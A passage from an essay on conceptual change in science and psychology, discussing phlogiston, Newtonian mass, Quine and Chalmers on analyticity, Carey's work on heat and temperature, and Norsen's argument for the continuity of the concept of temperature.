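| "Dephlogisticated air" | The gas that Priestley collected from the red powder | Oxygen |
| "Dephlogisticated air" | The product of some other preparations | Air enriched with oxygen |

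Kitcher can therefore say that Priestley made some true reports about oxygen, such as that candles burn better in it than in common air, although the theory behind his name for it was false. Lavoisier could repeat the experiment and check the report without sharing the concept. Kitcher's account also allows the two theories to be compared on the evidence. According to Hasok Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher grants that at first neither theory clearly fitted the observations better, and argues that the phlogiston theory later failed to account for new evidence from the 1780s.

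Some uses cannot be sorted so neatly. When Priestley wrote that dephlogisticated air was good for breathing, he might have meant the gas in his jar or any air without phlogiston. He believed these were the same, so he had no reason to choose between them, and his intentions may not settle which one the term referred to. Not everyone agrees, either, that the theory's central terms mostly failed to refer. James Ladyman argues in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) that the theory correctly described part of the causal structure of the world and that we can regard some of its central terms as referring.

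Kuhn had a different complaint. Suppose an editor replaces "dephlogisticated air" in Priestley's papers with "oxygen" in one place, "air enriched with oxygen" in another, and something else where neither will do. Each replacement refers to the right gas, but Kuhn says the result is a disjointed text. For example, Priestley's text might contain a sentence such as "Dephlogisticated air makes a candle burn brightly because, having lost its phlogiston, it can take up what the candle gives off." If the sentence begins with "oxygen" instead, it is still about the right gas, but the explanation after "because" no longer makes sense. Carey notes that using one word throughout mattered to Priestley because he thought everything dephlogisticated shared a property that explained how it behaved.

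The editor could instead keep the old words and explain them in a preface. To explain "phlogiston", the preface would also have to explain what these chemists meant by "element" and "principle", for which modern chemistry has no equivalent. Carey and Kuhn would both say that the reader of such a preface is learning a language. Whether the preface is also a translation seems to me mostly a question about how we use the word.

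Kitcher's method is often enough for comparing the two theories, but not for saying what Priestley believed, because his confidence depended on how he conceived of the gas rather than on which gas it was. Before he learned what Lavoisier meant by "oxygen", he could be almost certain that dephlogisticated air feeds a flame and have no opinion about Lavoisier's claim that burning bodies combine with oxygen.

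### Newton's "mass"

The circumstances of a particular use of "dephlogisticated air" often show which gas the speaker meant. Newton's "mass" is harder to interpret, because two modern quantities fit the same uses equally well.

*Meaning spaces* quotes a 1962 passage in which Kuhn denies that Newton's laws are simply a special case of Einstein's. Physicists can derive equations from relativity that look like Newton's and hold at low speeds, but Kuhn says the symbols in them still stand for Einstein's quantities. Newtonian mass, for example, is conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy.

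Relativity has two candidates for what Newton called mass: rest mass, which is the same at any speed, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60 per cent of the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, about the speed of the earth around the sun, its two masses differ by about five millionths of a gram, and at rest they are equal. Pointing to a lump of iron on a balance and saying "its mass" therefore does not select one quantity over the other.

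The laws that Newtonians used to explain the word do not determine a single reading of it either. The table shows how well four Newtonian statements hold in relativity on each reading.

| Newtonian statement | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False |
| Of two bodies with the same velocity, the one with more mass has more momentum | True | True |
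| Force always equals mass times acceleration | False | False |

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newton's word "mass" referred to. He proposed that it partially referred to both. A statement is then true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. The third statement in the table is true and the fourth is false, so we can assess parts of Newton's theory without choosing a translation. The first two are neither true nor false. Oddly, joining those two with "and" gives a false statement, because on each reading one of them is false.

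On Field's proposal, Kuhn is right that no single modern term can replace "mass" throughout Newton's theory, but a weaker form of Scheffler's strategy survives, since a statement can have a truth value even when its terms have no single reference. It is less clear how common such cases are. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions define its terms, but argues that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate. Many physicists now use "mass" only for rest mass, but this later convention does not show what Newton referred to.

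Kuhn describes how the uncertainty can stay hidden for generations. Some students might learn "mass" from the law that force equals mass times acceleration, and then discover the law of gravity by experiment. Others might learn the word from the law of gravity and discover the law of acceleration. The two groups would agree about every measurement and probably never notice the difference. But if the moon's motion failed to match the theory, the first group would be free to revise the law of gravity, and the second the law of acceleration. If neither change worked, they would have to revise both laws together, and Kuhn thinks they could not do this without changing what "mass" meant.

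The same difficulty arises for credences. Suppose a physicist in 1890 was 99 per cent sure that momentum is mass times velocity. When he later learns relativity, he distinguishes two claims where he had seen one, and they cannot both be true at high speeds. He cannot work out from his old credence of 0.99 how confident to be in either.

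## Telling a change of concept from a change of belief

Davidson thought nothing could force us to decide whether a friend's odd remark reflects his beliefs or what he means by his words. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Willard Van Orman Quine had raised a similar doubt about people who change their minds. If Quine was right, there may be no fact about whether astronomers after Copernicus changed what they meant by "planet" or only what they believed about planets. Kuhn's and Carey's claims would then be much less interesting.

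Quine attacked the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic sentences, whose truth also depends on how the world is. "All bachelors are unmarried" is the stock example of an analytic sentence, while "All bachelors are untidy" is synthetic. Quine argued that people test their beliefs in groups. Suppose a cook's thermometer reads 94 degrees in a pan of boiling water. She can give up her belief that water boils at 100 degrees, or keep it and blame the thermometer, the altitude or her eyesight.

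Quine concluded that people can hold any statement true, whatever happens, if they adjust enough of their other beliefs, and that "no statement is immune to revision". He thought even the logical law that either a statement or its negation is true could be revised, and some people had proposed dropping it to simplify quantum mechanics. He asked how that change differed in principle from replacing Ptolemy's astronomy with Kepler's, or Newton's physics with Einstein's.

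Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, takes Quine to be describing what people can rationally do, since little would follow if he meant only that people are sometimes stubborn or fickle. Topey, in *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms*, points out that on this reading the evidence would never favor one hypothesis over another, yet Quine says in "Two Dogmas" that believing in Homer's gods is a scientific error. Topey thinks Quine meant only that no experimental result can contradict a single hypothesis taken by itself. That claim is hard to deny, but it doesn't answer Quine's question about Kepler and Ptolemy.

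### Grice and Strawson's reply

In *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956), Paul Grice and Peter Strawson agreed that people might give up any sentence, but they distinguished giving up a sentence because it is false from giving it up because one has changed or dropped a concept. Rupert (2016) gives an example in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*. If "two plus two equals four" came to mean what "London is located in China" means now, it would be rational to stop believing the sentence, but nobody would have learned anything about arithmetic. Grice and Strawson could therefore say that an analytic sentence is one that nobody can rationally reject while its meaning stays the same.

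This reply needs a way to tell when a meaning has changed. Without one, people could protect any sentence by claiming that whoever rejects it is using the words differently. Quine had also argued that philosophers explain meaning through notions such as synonymy and definition, and then explain those notions through meaning. This circularity does not much trouble Chalmers, who thinks the same is true of causation, freedom and many other respectable notions. He is more concerned that there may be no principled line between changes of meaning and changes of opinion.

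### Carnap's test

Rudolf Carnap suggested a way to tell a change of concept from a change of belief in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (1955). To find out what a German speaker means by *Pferd*, a linguist describes various possible animals and asks whether the word applies to them. The pattern of answers over all possible cases is the word's intension. A sentence's intension is the pattern of cases in which the speaker would call it true or false. As Chalmers develops the idea, an expression has changed its meaning for a speaker if the speaker would now judge at least one possible case differently.

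Asking about possible cases is useful because the description settles the facts in advance. One could ask the boy who said that worms have short worms to imagine a small worm that hatched from a big worm's egg and will grow up to look just like the big one. If he says "Then it's a baby", he was only wrong about how worms reproduce, which is roughly what Khalidi thinks. If he accepts the story but still says that it isn't a baby because nobody has to look after it, he applies the word to different things than his mother does. If he then calls the same imaginary worm a baby when he is ten, the word has changed its meaning for him.

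The test needs three repairs. Someone who miscalculates might judge that 36 + 27 = 73 in every possible case, and Carnap's definition would then make this false sum analytic for her. Chalmers therefore asks what a person would judge after reasoning ideally. He also requires the descriptions to be so complete that an ideal reasoner would have no reason to reconsider. Finally, the words in the descriptions must keep their meanings. If the boy's understanding of "egg" or "grow" has changed by the time he is ten, his new answer may not show anything about "baby". The test can check those words only by relying on others, and Chalmers accepts that this leaves it incomplete.

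### Fred and the untidy bachelors

Chalmers also offers a version that uses ordinary pieces of evidence instead of complete possible worlds, and credences instead of verdicts. It applies conditionalization to sentences:

If a fully rational person learns E and nothing else, and the content of a sentence S does not change, then their new credence in S equals their old credence in S given E.

If the two credences differ even though the person was rational and learned only E, the content of S must have changed. The rule has to be about sentences, which can express different propositions at different times, because a proposition cannot change its content. Sentences containing words such as "today" can change what they express without any change of concept, and Chalmers sets them aside.

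In his example, Fred asserts that all bachelors are untidy. Fred then meets a tidy, unmarried man of 25. He says this man is no bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30, and he remains as confident of his sentence as before. To apply the rule, we need to know how confident Fred would have been earlier if asked to suppose that he would meet such a man. The table gives two possible answers, with invented numbers. B is the sentence "All bachelors are untidy", and E is Fred's evidence that he has met a tidy, unmarried 25-year-old.

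| Fred's credence | High prior conditional credence | Low prior conditional credence |
|---|---|---|
| In B, before the meeting | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| In B and E together, before | 0.045 | 0.01 |
| In E, before | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| In B given E, before | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| In B, after learning E | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The fourth row is the second divided by the third. In the middle column, Fred would have said all along that such a man had no bearing on his claim. His new credence is the one conditionalization requires, so there is no sign of a change in content. He had an unusual concept of a bachelor from the start. Chalmers calls this judgment prefigured.

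In the right-hand column, Fred would have admitted beforehand that a tidy 25-year-old would probably refute B. His initial credence in B given such evidence was 0.20, which allows for the chance that the man is secretly married or had tidied up for a visitor. Conditionalization therefore requires Fred to lower his credence in B to 0.20, but it stays at 0.90. Chalmers calls this judgment postfigured. If Fred is fully rational, the meaning of B has changed.

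Fred says the same thing to the young man in both cases, so his explanation alone could not tell us which case we were looking at. The numbers don't show which word has changed, though. When Fred later meets a 35-year-old with a spotless apartment, he points to the mess in the man's sock drawer and denies that the man is tidy. A mismatch here would probably come from "untidy" rather than "bachelor", but we would have to test other sentences containing each word to find out.

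Chalmers uses the rule to answer both of Quine's claims. If people could keep any sentence, whatever the evidence, without being irrational or changing its content, then no possible evidence could make a rational person's conditional credence in any sentence low. That is plainly false, as the figure of 0.20 illustrates. To answer the claim about giving sentences up, he borrows an example from Putnam, in which we discover that the furry creatures in our houses are robots controlled from Mars. We might then reject "All cats are animals". If our conditional credence in that sentence given the discovery was already low, rejecting it is ordinary learning, and the sentence was never analytic in the strong sense. If that credence was high and we reject the sentence anyway, we have either changed a concept or made a mistake. *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a handout for the book in which Chalmers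 developed the argument, concedes that Quine's claim about giving sentences up is not as obviously false as his claim about keeping them. Chalmers objects that Quine gave no good grounds for it.

### Rationality and evidence

A mismatch shows that Fred has changed a concept only if he has been rational. Chalmers replies that irrational people don't help Quine's case, since nobody doubts that they can cling to any belief. This is a fair reply to Quine, but the need to assume rationality limits what we can learn from the rule about an actual person. If Fred simply couldn't bear to lose an argument, his credences would show the same mismatch as if he had adopted a new concept. To tell which happened, we might ask him next week whether his unmarried 22-year-old nephew is a bachelor. If he says yes, he probably brought up the age limit only to avoid losing the argument.

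It is sometimes hard to know what an ideally rational person would say without first settling the question in dispute. Heck's *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority* gives the example "Marriage is the union of one man and one woman", which is close to how Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary defined the word. To find out whether the word's meaning has changed, Chalmers would have us ask what an ideally rational Webster would have said if he had known everything that has happened since. Heck replies that we can't answer this without first taking a view on moral, political and perhaps religious questions.

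People may also change how strongly they think one thing supports another. Chalmers sets such cases aside, but they matter for scientific revolutions. Kuhn thought scientists could reasonably differ in how much weight they give to simplicity. Suppose an astronomer comes to value simplicity more and therefore gives a theory more credence than he would once have said the evidence justified. Despite this mismatch, all his words may mean what they did before. Anyone using the rule would need some other way to tell this change of standards from a change of concepts.

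Chalmers points out that the vocabulary used to describe the evidence can change, because learning E usually doesn't involve using the sentence E. Fred sees the man and the apartment, and his earlier description only has to be true, in its earlier sense, of what he later learns. This works well enough for tidy apartments, candles in jars and the position of Mars. It would fail if Feyerabend were right that theories give even "The ball fell down" its meaning, because people on one side might then be unable to describe in advance what those on the other side would observe. On Kuhn's local version of incommensurability, the two sides usually share enough words to do so.

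### Changes that the rule misses

A mismatch in credences may reveal a change of content, but content can also change while credences match. Topey imagines that "equilateral" comes to mean what "equiangular" means now. People remain certain of the sentence "In Euclidean geometry, all equilateral triangles are equiangular", so their credences match perfectly although the sentence has changed its meaning.

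A match can also occur because people anticipate the change of concept. Heck supposes that someone discovers that most other people use "bachelor" for a man who is not in a sexually exclusive relationship, married or not, and that the dictionaries agree with them. She would then be right to reject "All bachelors are unmarried". But even before the discovery, her credence in that sentence conditional on it was low, so her credences match although she has changed what she means by the word. Something similar probably happened with Pluto. In 2005, many astronomers would have given "Pluto is a planet" a low credence on the supposition that the International Astronomical Union would vote for a definition that excluded it. When the union did so in 2006, these astronomers changed their verdict as they would have predicted, even though the definition was new.

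Chalmers allows that many people defer to their community in this way, and contrasts such words with his own use of "and". Heck thinks this leaves very few analytic sentences. The case shows that the rule can't detect every change of concept, but it doesn't refute the rule, which concerns only mismatches.

Topey argues that the rule can't detect any changes of concept, because a fully rational person's credence after getting the evidence would always match their earlier credence given that evidence. If several thousand English speakers told you that not all vixens are foxes, you would have good reason to change how you use "vixen". Evidence can therefore bear on what a word ought to mean, as well as on the facts. Topey thinks you should take this into account even when you only suppose that you have the evidence, so your credence in "All vixens are foxes" given all that testimony should already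 be low.

The same reasoning applies to Fred. His sentence could express the proposition that all unmarried men are untidy, for which his credence given E is 0.20, or that all unmarried men over 30 are untidy, for which it is 0.90. On Topey's account, his credence in the sentence given E should be his credence given E in whichever proposition the sentence ought to express once he has E. If meeting one tidy 25-year-old is a good reason to adopt the age limit, Fred should have seen that beforehand, and the figure in his table should have been 0.90. If it is a bad reason, as it surely is, he was not fully rational in changing the meaning. Either way, he does not rationally depart from conditionalization.

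This argument assumes that reasons for choosing words can't be separated from reasons for believing facts. Quine accepted that, but Chalmers thinks that practical purposes drive changes of meaning and are not evidence about the facts. He would presumably want Fred to keep the present meaning of "bachelor" fixed when supposing E. But Fred must then already know what counts as keeping a meaning fixed, which is what the rule was supposed to explain. Chalmers's rule is therefore most useful to people who already accept a difference between changing a meaning and changing an opinion. It gives a committed follower of Quine little reason to accept that difference.

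Rupert thinks the rule can also count something as a change of concept when it isn't. Everyday experience changes how people apply their concepts, largely through unconscious processes and often in ways they could not have predicted from a description of that experience. A beginning birdwatcher told to imagine a certain view of a distant bird might call it a crow. Once she is experienced, she may see that same view and confidently call the bird a hawk. The two judgments seem not to match, but she probably hasn't changed her concept of a hawk. Topey reports Chalmers's answer to similar objections, which is that someone who merely supposes the evidence can in principle reason just as well as someone who has it. That may be true of an ideal reasoner, but real people cannot do it, and we want to study real people's concepts.

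### Sentences nobody could understand before

The rule compares a new credence with an old one, so it can be applied when a familiar sentence takes on a new content. For example, a Ptolemaic astronomer has a credence near zero in "Planets travel around the sun", and it stays there whatever observations he supposes, including the phases of Venus that Galileo later saw. He may conclude from them that Venus goes around the sun, but he still counts the sun as a planet, and the sun can't travel around itself. Once he has become a Copernican, his credence in the sentence is close to 1. The rule should give a mismatch here, because "planets" now refers to a different kind.

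When a sentence is new to someone, as "Burning bodies combine with oxygen" was to Priestley, they have no earlier credence in it to compare with their later one. One objection to Chalmers's argument, listed in his own handout, is that people need not always have conditional credences.

We can't count every such gap as a new concept either. The woman who called her worms nightcrawlers had no credence in the sentence "Dew worms come up at night" before she heard the name, but she only had to learn a word, while Priestley had to learn a concept as well. The rule gives no result in either case, so it can't tell them apart. This is a serious problem for the rule because the concepts that most interest Kuhn and Carey often come with new words.

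### Carey's criterion

Carey holds that conceptual change occurs when people acquire a set of interdefined concepts together. The connections that fix the content of these concepts differ from those in the earlier system, which could not express some of the new concepts. Her way of telling this from a change of belief doesn't depend on a prior credence. She studies groups of concepts in actual children, whom she tests on many tasks, while Chalmers considers a single sentence and an ideally rational person.

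A child who has only learned that worms have babies may go on thinking about life and death much as before. If the child's whole system of concepts has changed, the answers about babies, animals, death and being alive should change at roughly the same time, and children who give the newer answer on one task should tend to do so on the others. Carey reports this kind of consistency in her studies of children's physical concepts. She also expects the new system to be hard to learn, and expects children to interpret what adults tell them in terms of the old one at first.

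Such evidence is much better than a single remark, but ordinary beliefs can change together too. Someone who learns that her accountant has been lying for years may revise dozens of beliefs about her money in an afternoon without acquiring a new concept. Carey's criterion excludes this case because it requires a change in the connections that fix content. We can apply the criterion only if we know which connections those are.

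Her theory of content has two parts. One is reference, which depends partly on causal connections between a symbol in the mind and the things it stands for. Reference alone would not explain how Priestley's concept of "dephlogisticated air" differed from Lavoisier's concept of "oxygen", since both often picked out the same gas. The other part is inferential role, the way a concept works in reasoning. Only some of that role helps to fix content, because if every inference did, every change of belief would be a change of concept.

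Lance Rips and Susan Hespos, two psychologists who commented on Carey's book, object that she must therefore say which inferences fix meaning and which merely express beliefs. Otherwise she can't distinguish a change of meaning from a change of belief. In the boy's case, she must say whether helplessness helps to fix his concept of a baby or is only something he believes about babies.

Carey has a fairly direct answer for the concepts she thinks infants are born with, such as object and agent. Innate perceptual mechanisms pick out the things each concept refers to, and certain inferences that stay the same throughout life fix the part of its content that reference leaves open. She can't give the same answer for "planet" or "germ", which people learn much later and whose surrounding theories they may overturn. For these concepts, she relies on finding groups of concepts that people acquire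 together and define through one another.

Carey also insists that evidence, rather than intuition, should decide what a concept means. The philosopher Edouard Machery accused her of relying on her intuitions instead. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, she replies that she has spent years working out from data what children mean by "alive", "heavy" and "five", and that she has tested both richer and leaner interpretations than the ones she chose. She agrees with Machery that the task is extremely difficult.

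This gives Rips and Hespos a method but not the general rule they want. Quine could still say that another interpretation, with different meanings and stranger beliefs, would fit the same answers. But interpretations that fit equally well can differ in how much they leave unexplained. If a child gives odd answers about babies, death and being alive, one interpretation may require a separate false belief for each answer, while another explains them all by a few connected concepts. The second then explains the answers better, even though they do not strictly rule out the first.

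## Splitting and merging concepts: the case of heat and temperature

A historian who finds a strange statement in an old treatise, like a psychologist who hears one from a child, has to work out whether it expresses a false belief or uses a concept that we lack. Carey asks the same questions about both kinds of evidence, an approach that the philosopher of science Nancy Nersessian named cognitive-historical analysis. The questions are what it would mean for someone to have one concept where we have two, what evidence would show it, and how acquiring the second concept would differ from changing a belief.

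The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget explained children's changing ideas about matter partly by growth in their general logical ability. Carey (2022), in *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist*, recalls thinking as a student that this explanation was unnecessary, because scientists' theories of matter have changed too, and nobody believes that Lavoisier was a better logician than Priestley.

Carey and Spelke wrote in 1996 that the comparison would require psychologists to accept that they find it as hard as historians do to tell a new concept from a growing stock of knowledge. Philosophers would have to accept that experiments can help with some very old questions about how theories change. Neither group has to believe that children are small scientists. Unlike most scientists, children mostly don't know that they are proposing a theory.

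### How a concept can change

In differentiation, two concepts replace one, and the later system no longer uses the old one. Galileo distinguished average velocity from velocity at an instant, whereas earlier thinkers had a more general notion of speed. If a hare naps during a race, the tortoise may have the higher average velocity, although the hare moves faster whenever it is running. Someone with only the general notion has no settled answer as to which animal is faster.

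Coalescence is the reverse process, in which people unite things they had thought fundamentally different. Aristotle separated natural motion, such as a stone's fall, from violent motion, such as the flight of a stone thrown upwards. Galileo came to see no real difference between the two and treated both simply as motion.

A concept can also change type. Before Newton, people thought of weight as a property a body had by itself. In Newton's theory, weight is a relation between bodies, so a stone would weigh less on the moon than on the earth.

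Carey uses "core" for the properties in a concept that explain the others. For example, we use inheritance to explain why children look like their parents. The core can change too. In Kuhn's example, chemists stopped treating water as essentially liquid.

A single such change need not make two theories incommensurable. Carey thinks incommensurability arises when differentiations and coalescences happen together. Her main historical example is the separation of heat from temperature.

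### Adding and averaging

A quantity is extensive if the amount in a whole is the sum of the amounts in its parts. Mass is extensive, and so is the amount of heat in a body. Temperature is intensive, meaning it does not add up in this way. When two equal cups of water at 40 °C are combined, the water is still at 40 °C but contains twice as much heat as either cup did.

Unequal amounts show the difference more clearly. Suppose we pour 100 grams of water at 80 °C into 500 grams at 20 °C, and no heat escapes. A calorie is the heat that warms one gram of water by one degree Celsius, so we can calculate how many more calories each portion has than it would at 0 °C.

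| | Mass | Temperature | Heat above 0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water | 100 g | 80 °C | 8,000 calories |
| Cool water | 500 g | 20 °C | 10,000 calories |
| Mixture | 600 g | 30 °C | 18,000 calories |

The heats add up to 18,000 calories. Dividing by 600 grams gives the temperature of the mixture, 30 °C, which is the average of the two temperatures weighted by mass. The cool water has a lower temperature but more heat, so either portion could count as having more "hotness".

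No single quantity can both add and average. Suppose it could, and that each of two identical cups has an amount q of it. If the quantity adds, the two cups together have 2q. If it averages, they have q. Both can be true only if q is zero. (Physicists now keep "heat" for energy that passes between bodies and call the energy inside a body its internal energy, but the argument is the same.)

We also define heat and temperature in terms of each other, as in the definition of a calorie. Unlike collies and poodles, which are both dogs, they are not varieties of one broader kind. A concept that fused them would therefore be incoherent by our standards, and it is hard to see how a competent scientist could have used one.

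### The Experimenters of Florence

Carey had read a one-line remark by Kuhn that physicists before Joseph Black, an eighteenth-century Scottish chemist, had not differentiated heat from temperature. She asked him how he knew, and how anyone could think with a concept that combined the two. Kuhn answered that he was only repeating other historians and that, as far as he knew, nobody had seriously studied either question. He said Carey would have to do the history herself and should start with a treatise by the Florentine Academy, which made the first systematic study of heat with a thermometer in the seventeenth century.

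Marianne Wiser, who had moved from physics to cognitive science, agreed to lead the project. She and Carey read the treatise together dozens of times in a word-for-word English translation by members of the Royal Society. Wiser also read it in Italian. They published the study in 1983 as "When Heat and Temperature Were One", a chapter in the collection *Mental Models*.

The academicians, who called themselves the Experimenters, described what happened when they added heat or cold to various substances. Wiser and Carey first took "degree of heat" to mean the temperature of the substance that was expanding, freezing or boiling, but then the tables in the treatise made no sense. Carey recalls that on about the thirtieth reading, Wiser noticed that the Experimenters were using the thermometer to measure the strength of the source of heat or cold, and that it wasn't in the substance being heated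 or cooled.

Wiser and Carey called the theory behind these experiments the source-recipient theory. In this theory, a source gives off heat or cold, which the Experimenters thought were two different substances, and the heat or cold acts on a recipient. A strong source of cold might freeze water, for example, and a strong source of heat might boil it. The degree of heat was both the source's power to produce such effects and how intensely hot the source was. In modern terms, it had some features of an amount of heat and some of a temperature.

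Their measurements did not help them separate the two. Some of their thermometers had 400 degrees and others 100. Thermometers of each type agreed with one another, but nobody had tied either scale to a fixed point, such as the temperature at which water freezes. The Experimenters often judged a source by how quickly the reading changed. That speed depends on both how hot the source is and how readily heat passes from it to the thermometer, so it measures neither temperature nor amount of heat.

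Black later asked how much heat it takes to warm a given weight of a substance by one degree. The Experimenters could not have asked this without one measure for the heat added and another for the rise in temperature. They would also have had trouble noticing that melting ice absorbs about 80 calories per gram while its temperature stays at 0 °C. Someone with a single notion of degree of heat would have to say that the ice gains heat without getting hotter, which sounds like a contradiction.

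The caloric theory, which became widespread in the eighteenth century, treated heat as a fluid and temperature as roughly how densely that fluid was packed in a body. This split the earlier concept of degree of heat into two. The theory also merged heat and cold, previously considered two substances, under one concept by treating cold as a lack of heat. Carey therefore calls the source-recipient and caloric theories incommensurable, although neither contains a word as foreign to the other as "phlogiston" is to modern chemistry.

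### McCarthy's question

John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote to Carey about the chapter and asked how anyone could "manage to remain confused" in this way (McCarthy 1983). He questioned the chapter's remark that, with only one substance involved, it made no difference whether people thought of a mixture as exchanging heat, temperature or something with properties of both. He objected that nobody can make sense of mixing unequal amounts without both an extensive and an intensive quantity, and that everyone knows a little cold water hardly cools a lot of hot water.

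He is right that people need an extensive quantity, but it need not be heat. If only water is involved, mass is enough. In the example, we can multiply each temperature by the mass of water at that temperature, add the results and divide by the total mass of 600 grams to get 30 °C, without mentioning heat. Someone who thinks that a big pot of hot water is a stronger source than a cupful can also explain why a splash of cold water barely affects the pot.

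Averaging temperatures by mass gives the wrong answer when the substances differ. If we pour 100 grams of mercury at 80 °C into 100 grams of water at 20 °C, the method predicts 50 °C, but the final temperature is about 22 °C. Mercury needs only about a thirtieth as much heat as the same mass of water to warm by one degree. *After chemistry and electricity, heat* records that experiments on the different heating effects of water and mercury led Black to the idea of specific heat in 1760.

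McCarthy's example of a concept that works until an awkward case comes along is an imagined law against attempting to bribe a public official. Courts convict people under it for twenty years without difficulty. Then one defendant claims he didn't know the man was an official. Another has offered money to an official whose term had just ended. A third has advertised for any official who would fix a drunk driving conviction, with nobody particular in mind. The law's wording doesn't settle whether any of them attempted to bribe a public official, and earlier cases hadn't raised the question.

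McCarthy wanted to represent in logic people's state of mind before they noticed such ambiguities, without building in the later distinctions. The same requirement applies to a model of the Experimenters' credences. Separate variables for heat and temperature would build in the distinction that Wiser and Carey say the Experimenters lacked.

### One concept, or two that seemed to go together?

Even if the Experimenters used one phrase where we use two, they need not have had an undifferentiated concept. They might have had the concept of temperature but no concept of an amount of heat, or the reverse. Or they might have had both concepts and used either quantity as a stand-in for the other, because they believed that a given amount of heat always warmed a given mass by the same number of degrees. We would expect to find different things in the treatise depending on which reading is correct.

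| Reading | What "degree of heat" should look like |
|---|---|
| They lacked one of the two concepts | It behaves like temperature throughout, or like an amount of heat throughout |
| They had both and thought them perfectly correlated | It stands for two quantities, with a rule, perhaps unstated, for getting from one to the other |
| They had one undifferentiated concept | It behaves like temperature in some places and an amount of heat in others, and nobody asks how the two are related |

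Carey reports the third pattern. In modern terms, the Experimenters used "degree of heat" sometimes for temperature and sometimes for an amount of heat. They never measured the two separately and, unlike Black, did not try to find out how they were related.

The mixed usage counts strongly against the first reading, but the second is harder to exclude. A tailor who believes that people's arm spans always equal their heights may measure only one of them and write down "length" for either. He has both concepts but sees no reason to compare them. If the Experimenters took a perfect correlation for granted, they too might not have mentioned it.

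Comparisons between large and small heat sources could help decide between the readings. On the second reading, the Experimenters believed that heat and temperature rise together in a given mass. They would still have known that a bathtub of warm water holds more heat than a cup of it, and would have needed to distinguish the two quantities when comparing such sources. If they still treated degree of heat as a single quantity in these comparisons, their belief in a correlation would not explain why.

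In their textbook *Physics*, Semat and Katz (1958) describe the older view as a belief that bodies at equal temperatures contain equal amounts of heat. This sounds like the second reading, but taken literally it means that the cup contains as much heat as the bathtub. Anyone who had a separate concept of an amount of heat and had ever carried hot water for a bath would be unlikely to believe that. Semat and Katz may be restating an undifferentiated concept in modern words.

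The best evidence would be how people reacted to a counterexample. If they had separate concepts of heat and temperature, they could understand the claim that equal amounts of heat warm water and mercury by different amounts, and Black's results would raise their credence in it. If they had only one concept, they would probably misunderstand the claim at first. Historians can't run this test on the Experimenters, but psychologists can run something like it on children.

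Wiser and Carey's strongest evidence is that their interpretation made sense of tables that had baffled them. This evidence shows fairly clearly what the thermometers were measuring, but it supports the claim about concepts less directly, because people with separate concepts of heat and temperature might also choose to measure a source. The single-concept diagnosis seems to me the most likely of the three, but it rests on a close reading of one treatise by one group of scientists.

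### Norsen's case for continuity

The physicist Travis Norsen draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of thermometers. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the concept of temperature stayed the same through two major changes of theory. At first, scientists could say little more than that temperature was the property that thermometers measure and that mainly determines how hot things feel. By the 1860s, they could identify a gas's temperature with the average energy of its molecules' motion from place to place:

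average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT

Here m is a molecule's mass, v its speed, T the temperature above absolute zero and k a constant. Physicists later defined temperature through entropy, S = k log g, where g is the number of microscopic arrangements a system could have while looking the same from outside. Temperature is then the energy needed per unit of added entropy at constant volume, T = dE/dS, where E is energy.

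The newest definition explains the one before it. In a simple gas of N molecules, g is proportional to E raised to the power 3N/2. Entropy therefore grows with energy at the rate 3Nk/(2E), and T, the reciprocal of that rate, is 2E/(3Nk). The average energy per molecule, E/N, is then (3/2)kT, as in the earlier definition. The newest definition also applies to radiation, which has no molecules. Physicists still accept that thermometers measure temperature.

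Feyerabend had used the same history to argue for incommensurability. In the older thermodynamics, heat never flows by itself from a colder body to a hotter one, but in the statistical theory it occasionally can. Feyerabend concluded that the two theories have different concepts of temperature. Norsen replies that the two theories differ about a law, and that we need the older concept of temperature even to state that difference. He thinks Feyerabend went wrong by assuming that a concept's meaning is its definition. On Norsen's view, a concept means the things it refers to, including their undiscovered features, and a definition only summarises what people know so far.

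This reply works well against Feyerabend and does not depend on Norsen's whole theory of meaning. The old and new kinds of temperature do not cut across each other as the Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds of planet do. Scientists who thought heat was a fluid and those who thought it was motion could agree on the temperature of a bucket of water and how to measure it. Norsen quotes Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who declined in 1780 to choose between the two theories because some phenomena favored each. They understood both hypotheses and could have given each a credence. In 1798 Benjamin Thompson showed that friction could produce heat with no apparent limit, which is hard to explain if heat is a substance stored in the body. Conditionalization naturally describes the effect of such evidence.

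Norsen's main case therefore concerns a later period than Wiser and Carey's. He asks whether scientists kept the concept of temperature once they had it, whereas Wiser and Carey ask what came before it. His account of the concept's origin partly supports theirs. The first thermometers, he says, were supposed to measure how warm things feel. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used one to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder. Through such puzzles, people learned to separate temperature from felt warmth. Norsen thinks they probably also had to separate it from heat, and he dates that process from Francis Bacon in 1620 to Black in the middle of the next century, a period that includes the Experimenters' work.

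The two accounts conflict only over Norsen's claim that physicists today mean exactly what people in the seventeenth century meant by "temperature". If having the concept requires separating temperature from heat, and Black later completed that separation, many people in the seventeenth century cannot yet have had it. Norsen could answer that their thermometers responded to temperature. But by his own account, ancient Greek devices that used heated air to move water did too, and he doesn't think their makers had the concept.

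## Children's concepts of weight, matter and life

In *On differentiation*, Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) questioned each child in several ways to find out what children mean by "heavy". They wanted to know whether young children have separate concepts of weight and density, only one of them, or a single concept that covers both. Density is how heavy something is for its size, so a wooden table can weigh more than a steel spoon even though steel is denser than wood.

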